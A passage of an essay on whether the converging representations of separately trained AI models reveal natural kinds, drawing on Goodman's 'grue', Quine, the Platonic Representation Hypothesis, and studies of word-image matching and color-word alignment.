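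Models are easier to study than the Norman farmer in one way, because a researcher can ask a model today about an emerald that no one will examine until 2090, and can repeat the question in many forms. The answers show what the model tends to predict, but not whether an unexpected answer comes from a different category or from a mistake, which is Davidson's problem again.

### What convergence would show

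Models trained separately, even on different types of data, often represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that they are converging on a shared model of reality. If so, we might not need to ask whose categories a model has, because all good models would end up with the same categories, the ones that exist in nature.

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations from text, images, sound and brain recordings share a structure. They reject the claim that this shared structure represents the fundamental structure of reality, and they take no position on whether it is accurate or whether the agreement between representations is growing.

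One study they review shows how the agreement works. A program started with the correct word-image pairs for about 21 concepts and had to match two new words to two new images. It chose the pairing in which each word's relations to the known words best matched its image's relations to the known images. This was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 83 known concepts, it was right about 90 percent of the time.

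Words can agree in this way without describing anything real. The English and Portuguese words for a dragon both lie close to words for serpents and monsters in their own languages, though there are no dragons. Ramidi and Scharp also use "grue" to make the point. Many of our ordinary words might need definitions as awkward as that of "grue" if we had to define them in terms of what is fundamental in nature, and agreement about such words would not make them any more fundamental.

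One proposal is that models trained on text and models trained on photographs share structure because both kinds of data record human experience. People come across mountains and trails in the same places, so the two appear together in both writing and photographs, and models trained on either will learn similar patterns. Photographs also reflect human vision, because ordinary cameras record roughly the band of light that people can see, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometers. Some of the agreement between an image model's colors and human color words therefore comes from the design of the camera.

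Some of the agreement may also come from the methods. Many models learn with similar training procedures, which can give their representations a similar shape. Ramidi and Scharp warn that kernel alignment, the measure that Loyola and colleagues used for color, can show misleading agreement. Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not fully reliable and treat their scores as comparisons between layers.

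The color results from Loyola and colleagues fit the explanation by shared sources. The models' arrangements of colors agreed across languages much better than they agreed with human perception. They call this "distributional universality", by which they mean that languages share patterns in how color words occur with other words. Small samples and shared wording weaken their scores, but the scores give no sign that the models had found an order in the colors beyond what people write about them.

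Convergence from shared sources is still some evidence, since people's experiences are similar partly because they live in the same world and have to cope with it. It could support the modest claim that certain groupings are useful to creatures like us, which is close to what Quine meant by a kind. It can't support much more, for two reasons specific to color. First, studies of convergence mostly compare distances, and the same distances are compatible with one word for green and blue or with two. Second, if *t* is still in the future, all the texts, photographs and brain recordings used so far date from before it, so even perfect agreement between two models would be the same whether the next emerald after *t* turned out to be green or blue.

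Better evidence would come from sources that have less in common. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds whose structure the researchers know, text from very different cultures, and recordings from other species. For color, researchers could train a model on measurements of the light that objects reflect, including ultraviolet and infrared, without color names or human judgments. If the model's groupings still had a boundary where English speakers separate green from blue, shared human sources would be a poor explanation for it. Quine thought color unimportant in nature, so he would not have expected such a boundary.
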